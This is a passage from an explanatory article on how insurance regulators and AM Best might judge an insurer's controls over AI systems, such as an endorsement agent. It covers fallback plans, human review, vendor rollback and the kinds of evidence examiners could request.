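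Meanwhile, customers keep asking for changes. Thirty removals a night at six minutes each take three hours, so a clerk can do them by hand. No team could process 40,000 renewals a night by hand, so for those the insurer needs either conventional software that it has kept in working order or a plan to extend existing policies for a few weeks on their old terms, if local law allows it. Version 5.0 of the NAIC's draft includes a question about whether an insurer reduced its staff when it introduced an AI system, which matters here because a fallback plan that relies on clerks doesn't work if they have left.

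### The evidence AM Best would look for

The records from a well-handled error can also help an insurer show that its controls work. According to the NAIC's minutes, Imsirovic told regulators that a written policy is not enough, and he named four kinds of evidence to look for. His talk did not change AM Best's rating criteria, but it is one of the clearest public lists of what an outsider might ask for:

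- An inventory of AI systems that shows which decisions each one touches and how much it can do alone. For the endorsement agent, it should show that removing a driver affects later claims.
- Testing and monitoring that led to action. The insurer should have the tests and approvals from before the release, and a record of what it did when monitoring later found a problem. The withdrawn permission and the look-back would both count.
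- A case in which human review changed the outcome. A reviewer who noticed "until June" in an email and rejected the removal would be a good example.
- Control over vendors and agents. The company should be able to see a vendor's change, test its effect, stop the system, and return to a safe version. Dated records of a practice stop and a practice return to the previous version would be better evidence than a description of the button.

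Examiners using version 7.0 of the supplement would also ask for documents, but Legal 500 notes that the regulators declined to adopt the formal rules of evidence that several commenters had proposed. Examiners would instead use their existing handbooks to decide when an answer needs supporting proof. This gives them some freedom, but it also means two insurers could face quite different demands.

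Imsirovic told the regulators that he would look for a pattern across this evidence rather than rely on one document. That is sensible, because an insurer chooses which examples to present and can probably find one good case of human review in any year. An examiner could avoid this by choosing 20 endorsements at random and asking the insurer to reconstruct each one, from the customer's request to the final state of the policy. If staff can reconstruct only 12, they would probably also struggle to find everyone affected by a mistake by the agent.
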